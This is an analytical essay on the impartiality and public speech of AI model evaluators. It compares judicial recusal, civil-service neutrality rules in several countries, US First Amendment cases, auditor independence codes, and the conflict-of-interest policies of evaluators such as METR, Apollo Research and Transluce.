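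Congress changed the law in 1974, partly because of Rehnquist's decision not to step aside, according to Oregon State University's *Actors in the Judicial Process*. Federal judges must now step aside whenever someone might reasonably question their impartiality, or if they expressed an opinion on the merits of the particular case as government employees. An essay published by the Federalist Society concluded that Rehnquist would clearly have had to withdraw under the new statute. Judges can still hold views on constitutional law in general, as Rehnquist had argued in the more persuasive part of his defense.

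### When nobody else can act

Rehnquist's concern about missing justices is related to the old rule of necessity, which lets a disqualified person decide a case if nobody else can. In *United States v. Will* (1980), federal judges sued over their own pay. Every judge who could hear the case had a stake in it, so the U.S. Supreme Court decided it anyway. A similar concern helped the cement commissioners, but Wilson observed that it did not help Khan, whose colleagues could decide without her.

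The federal ethics rule has a milder version, which lets the designated official consider how hard it would be to reassign the work. For example, if a tax auditor's child takes a management job at the company she is auditing, she might be allowed to finish if the audit is nearly complete, nobody else knows the case well, and other officials will review her conclusions.

Necessity matters a great deal to very small bodies. Suppose CAISSI had only two people who could test whether a model helps someone make a pathogen. One left the developer six months ago, and the other has publicly called this model a menace. If both stepped aside, the government might not test the model before release. A developer that wanted to avoid scrutiny would have a good reason to object to them.

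But an agency can also use necessity as an excuse. If it hires all its specialists from one company, it will repeatedly find that only they can test that company's models. Before relying on necessity, the agency should have to show that it looked elsewhere, for example at Britain's AI Security Institute, a national laboratory or a third-party evaluator. If it found nobody, the former employee could run the automated tests, where she would have little discretion, and an outsider could review the results. The agency should disclose her tie to the company in the report. Private evaluators with recusal clauses in their own policies may have the same difficulty if they employ few specialists.

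### Staying silent for a limited time

An institution can ask people to stay silent on a case while they work on it, instead of removing them. This prevents new grounds for objection, but it does not remove objections to what they have already said.

Under their code of conduct, federal judges should not comment publicly on the merits of a pending or impending case in any court, though they may explain procedure and teach law. In a well-known breach, Judge Thomas Penfield Jackson gave secret interviews to reporters while the government's antitrust case against Microsoft was still before him. In 2001 the D.C. Circuit removed him from the case and threw out his order to break up the company, although it found no evidence of actual bias and kept his findings of fact.

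The US Federal Reserve's rate-setting committee normally meets eight times a year, and its members and staff do not speak publicly about the economy or monetary policy around each meeting. Under the committee's long-standing policy, this blackout lasts about thirteen days, from the second Saturday before the meeting through the Thursday after it. At other times, members often give speeches and may even hint at how they will vote.

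The two rules also differ in purpose. The judges' rule protects the parties and public confidence in the court, while the blackout mainly lets the committee deliberate without sending confusing signals to financial markets. Nobody expects committee members to arrive without a view of the right interest rate. Setting a rate for the whole economy resembles rulemaking, so the central bank's practice would suit people who write AI danger thresholds. The judges' practice is a better model for people who test a particular company's product.

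Judges sometimes stay silent even about cases that have not yet arisen. In July 1981 Sandra Day O'Connor, then a nominee to the U.S. Supreme Court, refused to tell a senator whether *Roe v. Wade*, the Court's abortion ruling, was correct. In a letter held by the Reagan Library, she wrote that a prospective justice should not make public statements on issues that might later come before the Court, and cited Rehnquist's memorandum in support. AI evaluators who followed the same rule could make almost no public statements about AI.

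### A quiet period for model evaluations

An agency could adopt a weaker version of the judges' rule. Before assigning an evaluator to a model, it would ask her to list her ties to the developer and anything she had said publicly about the developer or its products. An ethics official with no stake in the developer would decide whether she could take part and would write down the reason.

Her quiet period and the stricter standard for anyone judging a particular company would both run from assignment to the final report. She would not comment publicly on the model, its developer or any rival model in the same comparison, but she could still discuss general policy unless a longer-lasting limit on staff speech applied. If she found a dangerous flaw, the agency would issue the warning, and she would keep any legal right to report wrongdoing. The developer should agree not to advertise favourable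 interim results while she cannot respond.

Once the report was out, the evaluator could explain and defend her findings. The agency would also need to set a fixed end date for her silence, perhaps ninety days after the last test, in case it never published the report, which could well happen at CAISSI.

Staying silent during a single pre-release test would be a modest burden. If the test took the full 30 days allowed under the American framework and the report took two more weeks, the evaluator would be silent about one company for about six weeks.

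The two sides in the Within dispute would disagree about how much a quiet period achieves. The majority emphasised that Dixon spoke during a case and Khan before one, which suggests that a quiet period deals with most of the problem. Wilson thought the timing of Dixon's speech mattered only because it showed which case he meant. If she was right, an evaluator who condemned a model the day before she was assigned to test it should still not take part, even if she says nothing more about it.

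Quiet periods are harder to apply when evaluation is continuous. An evaluator who did six such tests a year, one after another, would spend 36 weeks under some restriction, compared with about 15 at the Federal Reserve. If the developer kept revising its model, a new test could begin before the last report was out. An embedded evaluator's quiet period might never end, and the public would then hear nothing from some of the people who know the company best.

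The Federal Reserve's staff also watch the economy all year, but the committee makes its decisions on dates it announces in advance. Embedded evaluators could likewise publish on fixed dates and stay silent for two weeks before each report. But they could still call the company reckless one week and return to judging it the next, which the judges' rule is meant to prevent.

Rotation would work better. An evaluator could spend six months inside a company without commenting on it publicly, then move to other work once her report was out. She could then speak about the company, within the limits of confidentiality, but a colleague would do the next assessment. A body with only two specialists in a subject would find this very hard to arrange.

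## What may civil servants say in public about policy?

Civil-service neutrality rules last as long as the job, unlike a quiet period, which ends with the evaluation. Some of them cover opinions on policy in general. They usually apply to the staff of government AI institutes because those staff are public employees. An evaluator who signed a public call to halt frontier training would probably be within her rights if she worked for the US government. She would have to give notice first if she worked for the EU, and she could face discipline if she worked for the UK or Australian government.

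### Britain: permission first

The *Constitutional Reform and Governance Act 2010* requires British civil servants to be objective and impartial. *The Civil Service code* defines objectivity as basing advice and decisions on "rigorous analysis of the evidence", and it forbids staff to ignore inconvenient facts. Impartiality means that an official must not unjustifiably favour or disadvantage particular interests, which protects a developer whose model she tests. It also means that she must serve governments of any party equally well and behave so that future ministers could trust her.

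Civil servants may hold opinions, but the *Civil Service management code*, which departments must follow when they set their own staff terms, contains most of the limits on voicing them. It counts speaking or writing in public on "matters of national political controversy" as political activity, even by someone with no link to a party. The most senior staff and those in the grades just below them may not do this at all. The Welsh Government (2022) listed the restricted grades as the Senior Civil Service, Grades 6 and 7, and the Fast Stream, a training scheme for future leaders. More junior office staff need permission. Only staff in industrial and non-office grades may take part in politics freely. The Welsh Government had about 60 such posts, mostly held by craft workers such as stonemasons and carpenters.

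Managers should normally refuse permission only to staff in sensitive posts, such as those who closely advise ministers or regularly speak for the department to companies. Some jobs at the AI Security Institute fit that description. All office staff should avoid commenting on controversies that affect their own ministers' responsibilities, and they need clearance to publish anything that draws on their official experience. They may not answer policy surveys in their official capacity, even anonymously. If researchers polled experts on whether to pause AI development, an evaluator could not reply as an official.

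The AI Security Institute's 2026 job advert, *Research Engineer*, refers applicants to the Civil Service Code, though people on secondment from other employers may have different terms. The advert doesn't list civil-service grades, but base pay at the upper levels is about £62,000 to £75,000, roughly what departments pay Grades 7 and 6 in London, so the senior researchers are probably in the restricted group. The Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes* (July 2026) announced that the institute would move to the Cabinet Office, along with responsibility for AI strategy and public-sector AI adoption, so an evaluator who criticised the government's enthusiasm for AI would now be criticising her own department.

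Civil servants are also restricted in speaking about their own work. They have needed a minister's authorisation for media contact since 2015, according to the Institute for Government, a think tank. Markson (2025) reported in *New rules on officials speaking in public will have 'chilling effect'* that internal guidance then barred mid-ranking and senior officials from events with question-and-answer sessions or journalists present. White and Thomas, in *The government should not ban public servants from speaking in public*, agreed that ministers should be the main spokespeople but thought the ban would make policy worse. The government relaxed its position that October. The cabinet secretary confirmed that scientific and medical experts could continue their public and media work, Markson (2025) reported in *Think tank welcomes 'relaxation' of rules on civil servants speaking in public*.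 An evaluator explaining a test result could reasonably claim to be a scientific expert, though her claim would be weaker if she used the occasion to argue for a halt.

The institute's views can reach the public despite the neutrality required of British civil servants. On 29 November 2026 its directors, Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, wrote to the prime minister, Andy Burnham, whose office published the letter the next day. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) reported that they believed, though with great uncertainty, that AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to control them. Burnham quoted this to a parliamentary committee while setting out his plans for an international agreement. Ministers could thus use the directors' advice about risk to advocate a policy. A researcher at the institute who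 thought the directors were wrong would need permission to say so in public.

### The United States: parties, not policies

The main American law on political activity by federal employees, the Hatch Act of 1939, is much narrower. It restricts activity aimed at the success or failure of a party, a partisan group or a candidate in a partisan election. Employees may not run in such elections, raise money for candidates, use their official authority to influence an election, or campaign on duty or in a government building. Most may campaign in their own time, but career senior executives and the staff of certain agencies, including the NSA, may not take an active part in partisan campaigns even then.

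The Hatch Act would not stop an evaluator at CAISSI from signing a call to halt frontier training, because the call names no party or candidate. Even NSA staff may express opinions on political subjects as individuals. The evaluator would break the Act if she emailed colleagues from her desk urging them to elect a candidate because he supported a halt. Separate ethics rules forbid her to use her title in a way that implies government endorsement.

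The Act therefore does little about prejudgment. It was meant to stop politicians from using federal workers as campaign staff and to protect those workers from pressure to campaign. An evaluator could comply with it and still say repeatedly in public that a particular company's models are dangerous.

### The EU and Australia: loyalty to the employer

The EU's Staff Regulations, which govern officials of the European Commission, fall between the British and American rules. Article 11 requires officials to act objectively, impartially and loyally, and to take no instructions from outside their institution. Article 12 requires them to avoid behaviour that might reflect badly on their position. Article 17a recognises a right to freedom of expression, subject to loyalty and impartiality. An official who plans to publish anything about the EU's work must first notify the institution. The institution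 has 30 working days to object, which it may do only if it can show that publication could seriously harm the EU's legitimate interests. If it does not reply in time, the official may publish. These articles also apply to temporary and contract staff, so they cover the AI Office's technical specialists as well as its permanent officials.

The leading case is *Connolly v. Commission* (2001). Bernard Connolly headed the Commission unit that dealt with the European Monetary System and monetary policy. While on unpaid leave in 1995, he published *The Rotten Heart of Europe*, an attack on plans for a single currency, without asking for the permission the rules then required. The Commission dismissed him, and the Court of Justice upheld the decision. The judges accepted that officials have freedom of expression, even for views that offend, and that the Commission could refuse permission to publish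 only in exceptional cases. But Connolly had insulted his superiors and challenged the basis of a policy he was employed to carry out, which in the court's view destroyed the trust between him and his employer.

Australia's High Court went further in *Comcare v. Banerji* (2019). Michaela Banerji worked for the immigration department and posted more than 9,000 tweets under a pseudonym, nearly all of them outside working hours. Many were critical of the department, its policies and politicians of both main parties. The department found out who she was and dismissed her. She claimed compensation for the psychological injury that followed, arguing that the dismissal infringed the freedom of political communication that Australian courts find implied in the constitution.

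All seven judges rejected the argument. The implied freedom limits the laws parliament can pass but gives individuals no personal right to speak. The law required public servants to uphold the values and good reputation of an apolitical public service. The court considered this aim legitimate and the burden on speech proportionate, partly because penalties could range from a reprimand to dismissal. Her anonymity did not protect her, because people can often trace an anonymous author. The concern about exposure is sensible, but it means an official can break the rule before any reader knows that an official is speaking.

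Connolly and Banerji both attacked policies of the institutions they worked for. An AI evaluator who calls for an international halt is less obviously disloyal if her government has never considered one. If her minister has publicly rejected a halt, her position is closer to Connolly's and Banerji's.

### Limits in the American constitution

American agencies could write stricter rules of their own, but only within the limits of the First Amendment. In *Pickering v. Board of Education* (1968), an Illinois school board had dismissed a teacher, Marvin Pickering, for a letter to a newspaper criticising how the board raised money and how much it spent on athletics. The U.S. Supreme Court weighed his interest, as a citizen, in commenting on matters of public concern against the board's interest in running its schools efficiently, and ruled in his favour. The letter had not disrupted his teaching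 or the running of the schools, and although some of his figures were wrong, the board had not shown that he knew this or was reckless about their accuracy.

An AI agency would have a stronger case for restricting an employee's speech than Pickering's school did. CAISI's testing agreements are voluntary, so a developer could withhold its next model if one of the evaluators was campaigning against the industry. That would damage the agency's work in a way that Pickering's letter never damaged his school. But developers should not be able to get an evaluator silenced just by threatening to leave. A court would probably ask whether the agency could have kept the developer by assigning someone else to its model.

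*Garcetti v. Ceballos* (2006) removed the balancing test for speech that is part of the job. Richard Ceballos, a prosecutor in Los Angeles, wrote a memo recommending that his office drop a case because a police affidavit seemed inaccurate. He said his superiors then retaliated. Five justices held that employees who speak as part of their official duties are not speaking as citizens, so the First Amendment does not protect them from discipline for what they say.

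The First Amendment therefore gives an evaluator more protection for a public letter she signs in her own time than for a test report she writes as part of her job, although she knows far more about the subject of the report. Her agency can rewrite or withhold the report, and the First Amendment does not stop it from punishing her for the report's conclusions. The majority in *Garcetti* expected whistleblower laws to deal with the worst abuses.

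Pickering and Ceballos each complained of being punished for something they had already said. A general ban silences people before they speak, and *United States v. National Treasury Employees Union* (*NTEU*, 1995) requires a stronger justification for it. In 1989 Congress had prohibited federal employees from accepting fees for speeches and articles, even on subjects unconnected with their work. The plaintiffs included a postal worker who lectured on the Quaker religion and a microbiologist who reviewed dance performances. The U.S. Supreme Court thought that removing the payment would discourage a great deal of speech, even though the law still allowed employees to speak.

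The government therefore had to show that the harm it feared was real and outweighed the interests of a large group of employees and their possible audiences. It had almost no evidence of misconduct by lower-level staff, and it lost. The Court distinguished the Hatch Act, which it had upheld in 1973, because Congress had long experience of the abuses behind that law and had passed it partly to protect employees.

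*NTEU* would make it hard to defend a rule forbidding all CAISI staff to comment on AI policy. The government would need evidence that such comments had distorted tests or driven developers away, and it would have to explain why the rule covered staff who do no testing. A ban on discussing a model during its evaluation would be much more likely to survive a challenge, because it is temporary and closely tied to the work.

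European judges have been more willing to accept advance bans. In *Ahmed v. United Kingdom* (1998), the European Court of Human Rights upheld British limits on the political activities of senior local government officers. The limits applied to officers because of their posts, regardless of what they had said. Britain could probably defend its rules for civil servants in restricted grades on similar grounds.

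### Rights without job security

American officials' rights to speak protect them less if they can lose their jobs without a hearing, and that risk grew in 2026. In February the Office of Personnel Management (OPM) issued a final rule creating a new category of federal job, Schedule Policy/Career. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Schedule Policy/Career* (2026), the category covers career posts of a "confidential, policy-determining, policy-making, or policy-advocating character". Employees in these posts lose the usual procedures and appeals when an agency dismisses them.

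President Trump applied the rule on 3 June with Executive Order 14410. *Trump's edict making 8,000 feds at-will employees draws swift outcry* (Wagner, 2026) reports that agencies had one week to reclassify about 8,000 workers. That was far fewer than the roughly 50,000 the Economic Policy Institute had expected. Protect Democracy's *Amended Complaint* (2026), filed in an existing lawsuit three weeks later, argued that the new schedule strips career staff of protections that Congress required.

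The change also weakens the safeguard that the *Garcetti* majority relied on. Bloomberg Government's *Trump Eases Path to Firing Federal Workers in Landmark Rule* reported that reclassified employees can no longer take complaints of whistleblower retaliation to the Office of Special Counsel, an independent agency. Each department will handle its own employees' complaints instead. An official who faces retaliation for saying that her superiors hid a test result may have to complain to their department.

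An evaluator who only runs tests doesn't fit the description of a policy post very well, but a colleague who drafts guidance or briefs the White House fits it better. That colleague would still have First Amendment rights. In *Rankin v. McPherson* (1987), the U.S. Supreme Court held that a public employer may not punish an employee for protected speech, even if it could dismiss her for no reason. But she would find it harder to enforce those rights, and courts tend to give employers more latitude over staff who make policy.

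The administration has also dismissed career staff outside the new schedule, claiming direct presidential power under Article II of the Constitution. Wagner (2026), in *Judge*, reported in October that Jesse Furman, a federal judge in New York, had ruled that such dismissals violate civil-service law and the separation of powers. In December Chuzi (2026), who represents dismissed employees, argued in *Article II firings don't erase federal employees' civil service protections* that this and another recent ruling should help other career workers who received similar dismissal letters. The question is not settled, because the full federal appeals court that hears most civil-service cases agreed in June to hear another challenge (Wagner, 2026, *In rare move, full appeals court agrees to hear case*).

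### Can a contract or licence silence a private evaluator?

If the government relied on outside evaluators such as METR, it could not simply apply its staff rules to them, but it might attach conditions to a contract, grant or licence.

In *Agency for International Development v. Alliance for Open Society International* (2013), known as *AOSI*, the U.S. Supreme Court voted six to two to strike down a condition that Congress had placed on public funding to fight HIV and AIDS. Groups that received the money had to adopt a policy explicitly opposing prostitution, which some of them feared would alienate people they were trying to help. Under the ruling, the government may decide what its programme pays for, but it may not use the money to control what recipients say outside the programme. The groups had not challenged another condition, which barred them from using the grant to promote legalising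 prostitution.

On this reasoning, an agency that hired METR could decide what went into the report it was paying for, and could refuse to fund campaigning. It would find it harder to make METR stop warning about loss of control on METR's own website at METR's own expense. *AOSI* was about forcing a group to state a belief, but the Court had also rejected a condition that imposed silence. In *FCC v. League of Women Voters* (1984), it struck down a law that barred public broadcasters from airing editorials if they accepted federal grants. Under that law, a station that got only 1% of its income from those grants could not air editorials at all.

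The government's best reply is that it is buying an impartial assessment, which a contractor that campaigns on the subject cannot supply. The condition would then define the programme instead of reaching beyond it. Chief Justice Roberts admitted in *AOSI* that this distinction "is hardly clear", because officials can describe a programme broadly enough to include any condition. A clause forbidding comment on the model under test would probably count as defining the programme, but one forbidding the contractor's staff to discuss AI policy for the length of a three-year contract probably would not.

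Contractors also have some protection against retaliation. In *Board of County Commissioners v. Umbehr* (1996), a Kansas county ended a contract with a rubbish collector who often criticised its commissioners. The U.S. Supreme Court held that a version of the *Pickering* balance applied to him too. It did not decide whether people bidding for a first contract have the same protection, so an agency might find it easier to avoid hiring a critic than to dismiss one.

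The government has less freedom to restrict evaluators' speech through licensing than as their employer, because licensing regulates private citizens. In *NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018), the U.S. Supreme Court refused to treat professionals' speech as a category that generally deserves less protection. A licence that barred evaluators from advocating a pause in AI development would restrict speech because of its subject, so the government would need a compelling reason and a narrowly drawn rule. Requiring evaluators to disclose who pays them would be legally safer.

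These protections apply only against the government. If a developer gives a private evaluator access to its models in return for a promise not to comment on company policy, the First Amendment does not void the promise. Foreign organisations also have less protection. When *AOSI* returned to the Court in 2020, the justices held that the groups' foreign affiliates could not rely on the First Amendment for their activities abroad.

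### Before, during and after the job

Neutrality codes mainly regulate what people do while they are civil servants. A British researcher who signed an open letter as a university lecturer does not break the Civil Service Code by later joining the AI Security Institute. The institute must recruit fairly, openly and on merit, and the Civil Service Commission's *Supporting urgent and specialist recruitment to meet a government priority* (2026) described how it had hired specialists under those principles. A manager could still ask an applicant whether she would be able to give ministers evidence that undermined her letter, since the job includes giving such evidence.

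Her old signature may stay online after she starts work, but it would be unreasonable to treat each day it stays there as a new act of advocacy. Asking her to remove it would also make her record harder for outsiders to find. It would be more sensible for the employer to ask her not to renew it, promote it or add her new job title to it.

Limits on public comment are strictest during service, but membership of an organisation can matter too. British civil servants must declare conflicts of interest, and the Management Code says these can arise from belonging to societies and other organisations. An evaluator who is active in a campaign group may therefore need to tell her managers, even if she never speaks in public. It is unclear whether she would have to declare an opinion alone.

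After leaving, officials are generally free to advocate again but must still protect confidential information, as British and EU rules both provide. In the United States, staff who had access to secrets may have to submit their writing for review before publication. In *Snepp v. United States* (1980), a former CIA officer had to give the government all the profits from a book he had published without this review, although the government did not claim that the book contained classified information. A former evaluator could campaign for a halt the day after resigning, but she could not support her case with unpublished test results, even if those results had convinced her.

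### What neutrality protects

The traditional argument for neutrality is that ministers need to trust their officials. A minister who expects her staff to criticise her in public will stop confiding in them, and they will be less able to correct her mistakes. Ministers from a new party may also suspect officials who campaigned for the old one's policies, and could replace experienced staff with loyalists at every change of government. An AI institute would then lose specialists who take years to train, and might give a different account of the same risk after each election.

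Frank advice is easier to give in private. An official who privately tells a minister that his favourite scheme will fail does not humiliate him, and she can change her mind later without the public noticing.

An evaluator who keeps her opinions to herself still holds them, and she has as much discretion over her tests as one who speaks out. *The Civil Service code* forbids her to let personal political views determine her advice, but it gives no method for telling when they have. Neutrality rules also barely cover loyalty to the employer's own position. If ministers want AI companies to invest in the country, a perfectly obedient civil servant may favour the companies, and her public statements won't reveal it.

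The argument about trust is therefore strongest for officials who advise ministers, and it is a better reason for limiting attacks on the government than for banning all comment on AI. Evaluators also need the trust of developers and the public, but declaring past advocacy and having a second person check the judgements it is most likely to affect would help more than restricting what they say. In *Political neutrality*, New Zealand's Public Service Commission also recognises that some professional and statutory roles involve public advocacy, and asks the people in them to stay politically neutral while doing it. This instruction is awkward, but it does allow for the possibility that an expert's duty to the public requires her to speak.

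### The signatory and the sceptic as civil servants

Suppose the signatory and the sceptic made their statements while they were civil servants, but in their own time, under their own names and without using official information.

At Britain's AI Security Institute, both could be in trouble. Whether to halt frontier training is now arguably a matter of national political controversy, and AI risk certainly falls within their ministers' responsibilities. If they were in a restricted grade, they could not have got permission. As written, the rule applies equally to both. Since the directors' letter, however, the sceptic would stand out more, because he would be contradicting his own institute. The signatory's fears are closer to the official view, though her remedy is not.

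At CAISSI, neither statement would breach the Hatch Act. If the agency disciplined the two employees for their statements, the *Pickering* balance would probably favour them, unless the agency could show that a developer had withdrawn or that their work had suffered. The Constitution would not stop the agency from reassigning either of them for what they wrote in an official report.

At the EU's AI Office, each should have given notice if the statement dealt with the EU's work. The signatory asked for more than the AI Act requires but did not attack the Act. The sceptic may have a harder time. The Act places extra duties on providers of the most capable models because those models could pose systemic risks. If he helps to enforce those duties while telling the public that the risks are imaginary, he begins to resemble Connolly, though a measured article would be safer than a book that insulted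 his superiors.

In Australia, a civil servant who makes a single moderate statement might receive a warning or no penalty, but one who posts hostile comments about the minister for years could be dismissed, even if the posts are under a pseudonym.

None of the four systems would normally treat the same statements as misconduct in office if the civil servants had made them before joining. The employer would have to rely on recusal, reassignment or a check on their work, and the developer or the campaign group could still object to them.

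## What do the rules for auditors and private AI evaluators say about taking sides?

Outside government, the signatory and the sceptic would have more freedom to speak. Private auditors and evaluators work under professional codes, certification standards, their employers' policies and contracts with the companies they check. These rules mostly address checkers who are too close to the company. They give much less coverage to checkers who have campaigned against it or have strong opinions about the whole industry.

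### The accountants' five threats

Financial auditing has the most developed rules. A company hires an outside accounting firm to check its accounts, and investors rely on the firm's opinion even though the company pays for it. The International Ethics Standards Board for Accountants (IESBA) publishes the main international code of ethics, and many national professional bodies adopt or adapt it. Under the code, an auditor must be independent in mind, so that nothing compromises her judgement. She must also be independent in appearance, which means avoiding situations that would lead a reasonable and informed third party to conclude that her judgement was compromised. This second requirement is close to the apprehension-of-bias standard.

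The code names five threats. An accountant who owns shares in the client faces a self-interest threat, and one who checks figures that her own firm prepared faces a self-review threat. A long or close relationship with the client's managers is a familiarity threat, and a hint from them that they might hire another firm is an intimidation threat. An advocacy threat is the danger that an accountant will promote a client's position so strongly that she loses her objectivity. She might recommend the client's shares, lobby for legislation on its behalf or represent it in a dispute.

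An auditor who finds a threat to her impartiality must decide whether a reasonable third party would consider it acceptable. If not, she has to remove the cause, add a safeguard such as a review by someone outside her team, or turn down the work.

The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) applies similar principles to the auditors of public companies. It first considers whether a relationship or service gives the auditor an interest shared with the client or in conflict with the client's. It also considers whether she would be auditing her own work or acting as the client's manager, employee or advocate. She fails the general test if a reasonable investor who knew all the relevant facts would conclude that she could not judge impartially.

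### Does campaigning against a client count?

Both sets of rules define advocacy as speaking for a client, so the definition doesn't cover an auditor who campaigns against a client. It probably leaves this case out because it is rare. Companies choose their auditors and are unlikely to hire a known opponent, so auditors are usually under pressure to be lenient. This reasoning is weaker for AI, where a government agency may assign the evaluator and some private evaluators take no fee.

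Other parts of the accountants' rules cover some kinds of hostility. The IESBA code treats an actual or threatened lawsuit between an auditor and a client as a source of self-interest and intimidation threats. The SEC's reference to conflicting interests could cover the same situation. The IESBA code also forbids accountants to let bias compromise their judgement, and it warns them about confirmation bias, the tendency to give more weight to evidence that fits an existing belief. These provisions are the code's closest equivalent to a rule on prejudgment, but they concern the accountant's own thinking and do not address what she has said in public.

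Neither set of rules stops an auditor from having a policy position. She could argue that every large company should publish its carbon emissions and then audit an oil company's accounts. Accounting firms regularly comment in public on draft accounting rules. This tolerance makes sense because an auditor's opinion about climate disclosure has little effect on whether she counts the company's debts correctly. An AI evaluator's opinion about catastrophic risk is closer to what she has to assess, and she has fewer settled methods to keep it out of the result. This makes the tolerance shown to auditors a weaker precedent for AI than it first appears.

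### Certification bodies

A certification body checks a product or organisation against a published standard and issues a certificate if it passes. ISO/IEC 17065, the international standard for bodies that certify products, requires them to look continually for risks to their impartiality, which can come from ownership, management, staff, shared resources, finances, contracts or marketing. People who have consulted on a product cannot decide on its certification for a set period, often two years. The body must also have a way to hear from a range of interested parties without any single interest dominating.

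A note to that standard's definition of impartiality lists "freedom from prejudice" and "open-mindedness" as related terms, but the standard's detailed requirements are about relationships and commercial pressure. A certifier could meet every requirement without asking its staff what they thought of the product beforehand.

ISO/IEC 42006, published in 2025, is for bodies that certify a company's AI management system, the procedures it uses to govern its AI. Certification does not mean that a particular model is safe. The standard builds on ISO/IEC 17021-1, an older standard for certifiers of management systems, which lists self-interest, self-review, familiarity and intimidation as examples of threats to impartiality. The list omits advocacy, which the accountants' rules include as a fifth threat.

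Article 31 of the EU AI Act applies to notified bodies, organisations that EU governments authorise to assess certain high-risk AI systems. A notified body must be independent of the system's provider, anyone else with an economic interest in the system, and the provider's competitors. Its managers and assessors may not engage in "any activity that might conflict with their independence of judgement". The article specifically mentions consultancy, but the wording could also cover an assessor who campaigned against a provider while assessing its system. Applying it to a general call for slower AI development would be a stretch. The AI Office supervises frontier general-purpose models, and Article 31 does not govern their evaluators.

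### Money, jobs and families

Evaluators of frontier models have written most of their own rules. The AI Evaluator Forum's standard, AEF-1, sets minimum conditions for calling an evaluation independent. Under clause 2.2, the developer must not have exercised organisational or financial control over the evaluator. Clause 2.3 requires the evaluator to publish and follow a conflict-of-interest policy, and clause 2.4 requires it to disclose conflicts relevant to the particular evaluation.

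Evaluators disagree about funding. Apollo Research, which tests whether models deceive their developers, generally asks to be paid a market rate, according to its *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025). It refuses fees that depend on the result and takes no other grants or investments from organisations it evaluates. METR, by contrast, takes no money from companies.

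Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, may accept money from developers and their employees but publishes how much it receives. According to its *Independence and Transparency Policy*, Anthropic employees supplied 32% of its revenue in 2025 from their personal holdings, and OpenAI employees supplied another 6%. These donations were unrestricted, and no developer gave money as an organisation. The policy forbids funding that would let a funder control Transluce's findings or rule out a subject of research. Transluce might still hesitate to anger the Anthropic employees who provide nearly a third of its revenue, but readers can take this into account because the figure is public.

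Transluce owns no equity in any AI developer. It recuses people from evaluating a developer's systems if they work for that developer or have a significant financial interest in it, including one held through a spouse, partner or dependent. Apollo recuses anyone with a financial interest in the organisation under evaluation. Neither rule mentions friendships, although Transluce also requires its staff to report potential conflicts more generally and may give their work extra scrutiny.

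Under METR's policy, staff write down the full details of a potential conflict and ask whether, if METR published them, "a reasonable person not affiliated with METR" would have materially less trust in the assessment. This test is better than a list of forbidden assets because it can cover an old quarrel or a close friendship, but it relies on METR's own staff to judge what a reasonable person would think. Bak-Coleman quoted the policy against METR, arguing that the donors and careers METR shares with the industry would fail the test.

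### Gaps the critics found

Bak-Coleman identified a gap in the employment question on AEF-1's checklist, which asks whether evaluation staff "simultaneously work for" the developer or its direct competitors. Someone who resigned from the developer last week, or who is negotiating for a job there, can answer no. He reported that one member of METR's team assessing Anthropic was in talks about a job at the company, and that METR had still recorded "No". He also named a researcher who left OpenAI, joined METR and contributed to a report that evaluated OpenAI. The scientific journal *PNAS* treats interests from the previous 48 months as relevant.

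Readers learn little from a standard like AEF-1 if an evaluator can answer "No" while discussing a job with the company under assessment. METR can reply that AEF-1 is only a minimum, and that readers can learn about such problems from METR's own disclosures, which Bak-Coleman cited. But adding pending offers and past employment, as in the US federal one-year rule, would be easy.

Clause 2.2 also leaves a gap for competitors. It covers control by the developer under evaluation, so it would not by itself exclude an evaluator controlled by a rival. Bak-Coleman's example was Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of models. Anthropic invested in Goodfire in 2025, and OpenAI named it as an assessor in 2026. Bak-Coleman acknowledged that it is unclear from the public announcements whether Anthropic has any control over Goodfire. If Anthropic still holds the stake, AEF-1 would require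 Goodfire to disclose it but would not bar the arrangement. Article 31's requirement of independence from competitors would be a better rule to copy.

SE Gyges questioned where METR's donations ultimately come from. He wrote that its recent funding included $10 million from a programme at the RAND Corporation, a research institute, which Coefficient Giving had funded. Coefficient Giving's main funders are investors in Anthropic, and its former chief executive, Holden Karnofsky, now works at Anthropic and is married to its president. SE Gyges suspected a tacit understanding that the RAND money would go to METR, but conceded he could not prove it. He also thought it inconsistent to refuse cash from AI companies while accepting free use of their models worth millions of dollars.

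METR says on its website that independent funding has been crucial to its accuracy, and names varied supporters, including the Pew and Packard foundations and Britain's AI Security Institute. It also bans donations from frontier developers' employees, which is stricter than Transluce's rule. This answers the charge that Anthropic pays for METR's conclusions fairly well, but is a weaker answer to the suspicion that donors with a shared outlook decide which evaluators exist. A donor who fears losing control of AI will prefer an evaluator who studies that risk, and can influence the choice of tests without asking for a particular result.

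SE Gyges's comparison with accountants is strongest on personal ties. In 2016 Ernst & Young agreed to pay $9.3 million to settle SEC charges that two of its audit partners had become too close to executives at companies they audited. One of the relationships was romantic. METR discloses social ties in general terms, but an accounting firm would have to decide whether a particular tie disqualified the auditor.

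SE Gyges was less fair in treating METR as though it had claimed to be an official auditor. Amodei, not METR, compared embedded evaluators to bank supervisors. An older post, *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, described METR's early work with Anthropic and OpenAI as informal pilots and noted that METR had no formal access commitments. Still, SE Gyges had a point that METR should have corrected Amodei's comparison, since a bank cannot dismiss its supervisor.

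### What evaluators may say

These rules on money and relationships barely cover opinions. The main written limits on what METR's staff may say are in its confidentiality policy. METR explained in February 2026 that staff should base any comments about AI developers on public information. They may make specific points, such as that a company's safety plan lacks a component METR recommends, but they should avoid "overall / blanket statements" about developers except in official communication. METR's examples of such statements are claims that a certain company, or every company, has nothing close to some level of capability.

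This rule is meant to stop leaks. If someone who has tested a secret model says that no company can do a certain task, listeners may infer what the secret model can't do. For the same reason, METR warns staff against betting in public prediction markets on subjects they may have inside knowledge about. The rule would restrict some case positions, but it would not stop an employee from calling for a halt to frontier training, because that reveals nothing about any developer's model.

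METR's founder, Beth Barnes, has described a broader aim of being boring and neutral, and of trying to "explain not persuade". This is sensible guidance for writing reports, but it doesn't settle what staff may do in their own time. It is also hard to follow completely when METR's stated mission is to help the world avoid catastrophic mistakes with AI, because a report that clearly explains the risk of such a mistake will persuade some readers to support regulation.

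Apollo's norms commit it to communicating findings truthfully and to offering "justifiable, grounded policy proposals" based on its work. It therefore expects to take policy positions, provided they rest on evidence, and its chief executive, Marius Hobbhahn, has spoken about misaligned AI in the U.S. Senate. These norms let Apollo's staff use their expertise, but the staff must judge for themselves whether their evidence justifies a proposal, and they may too readily accept conclusions they already favour.

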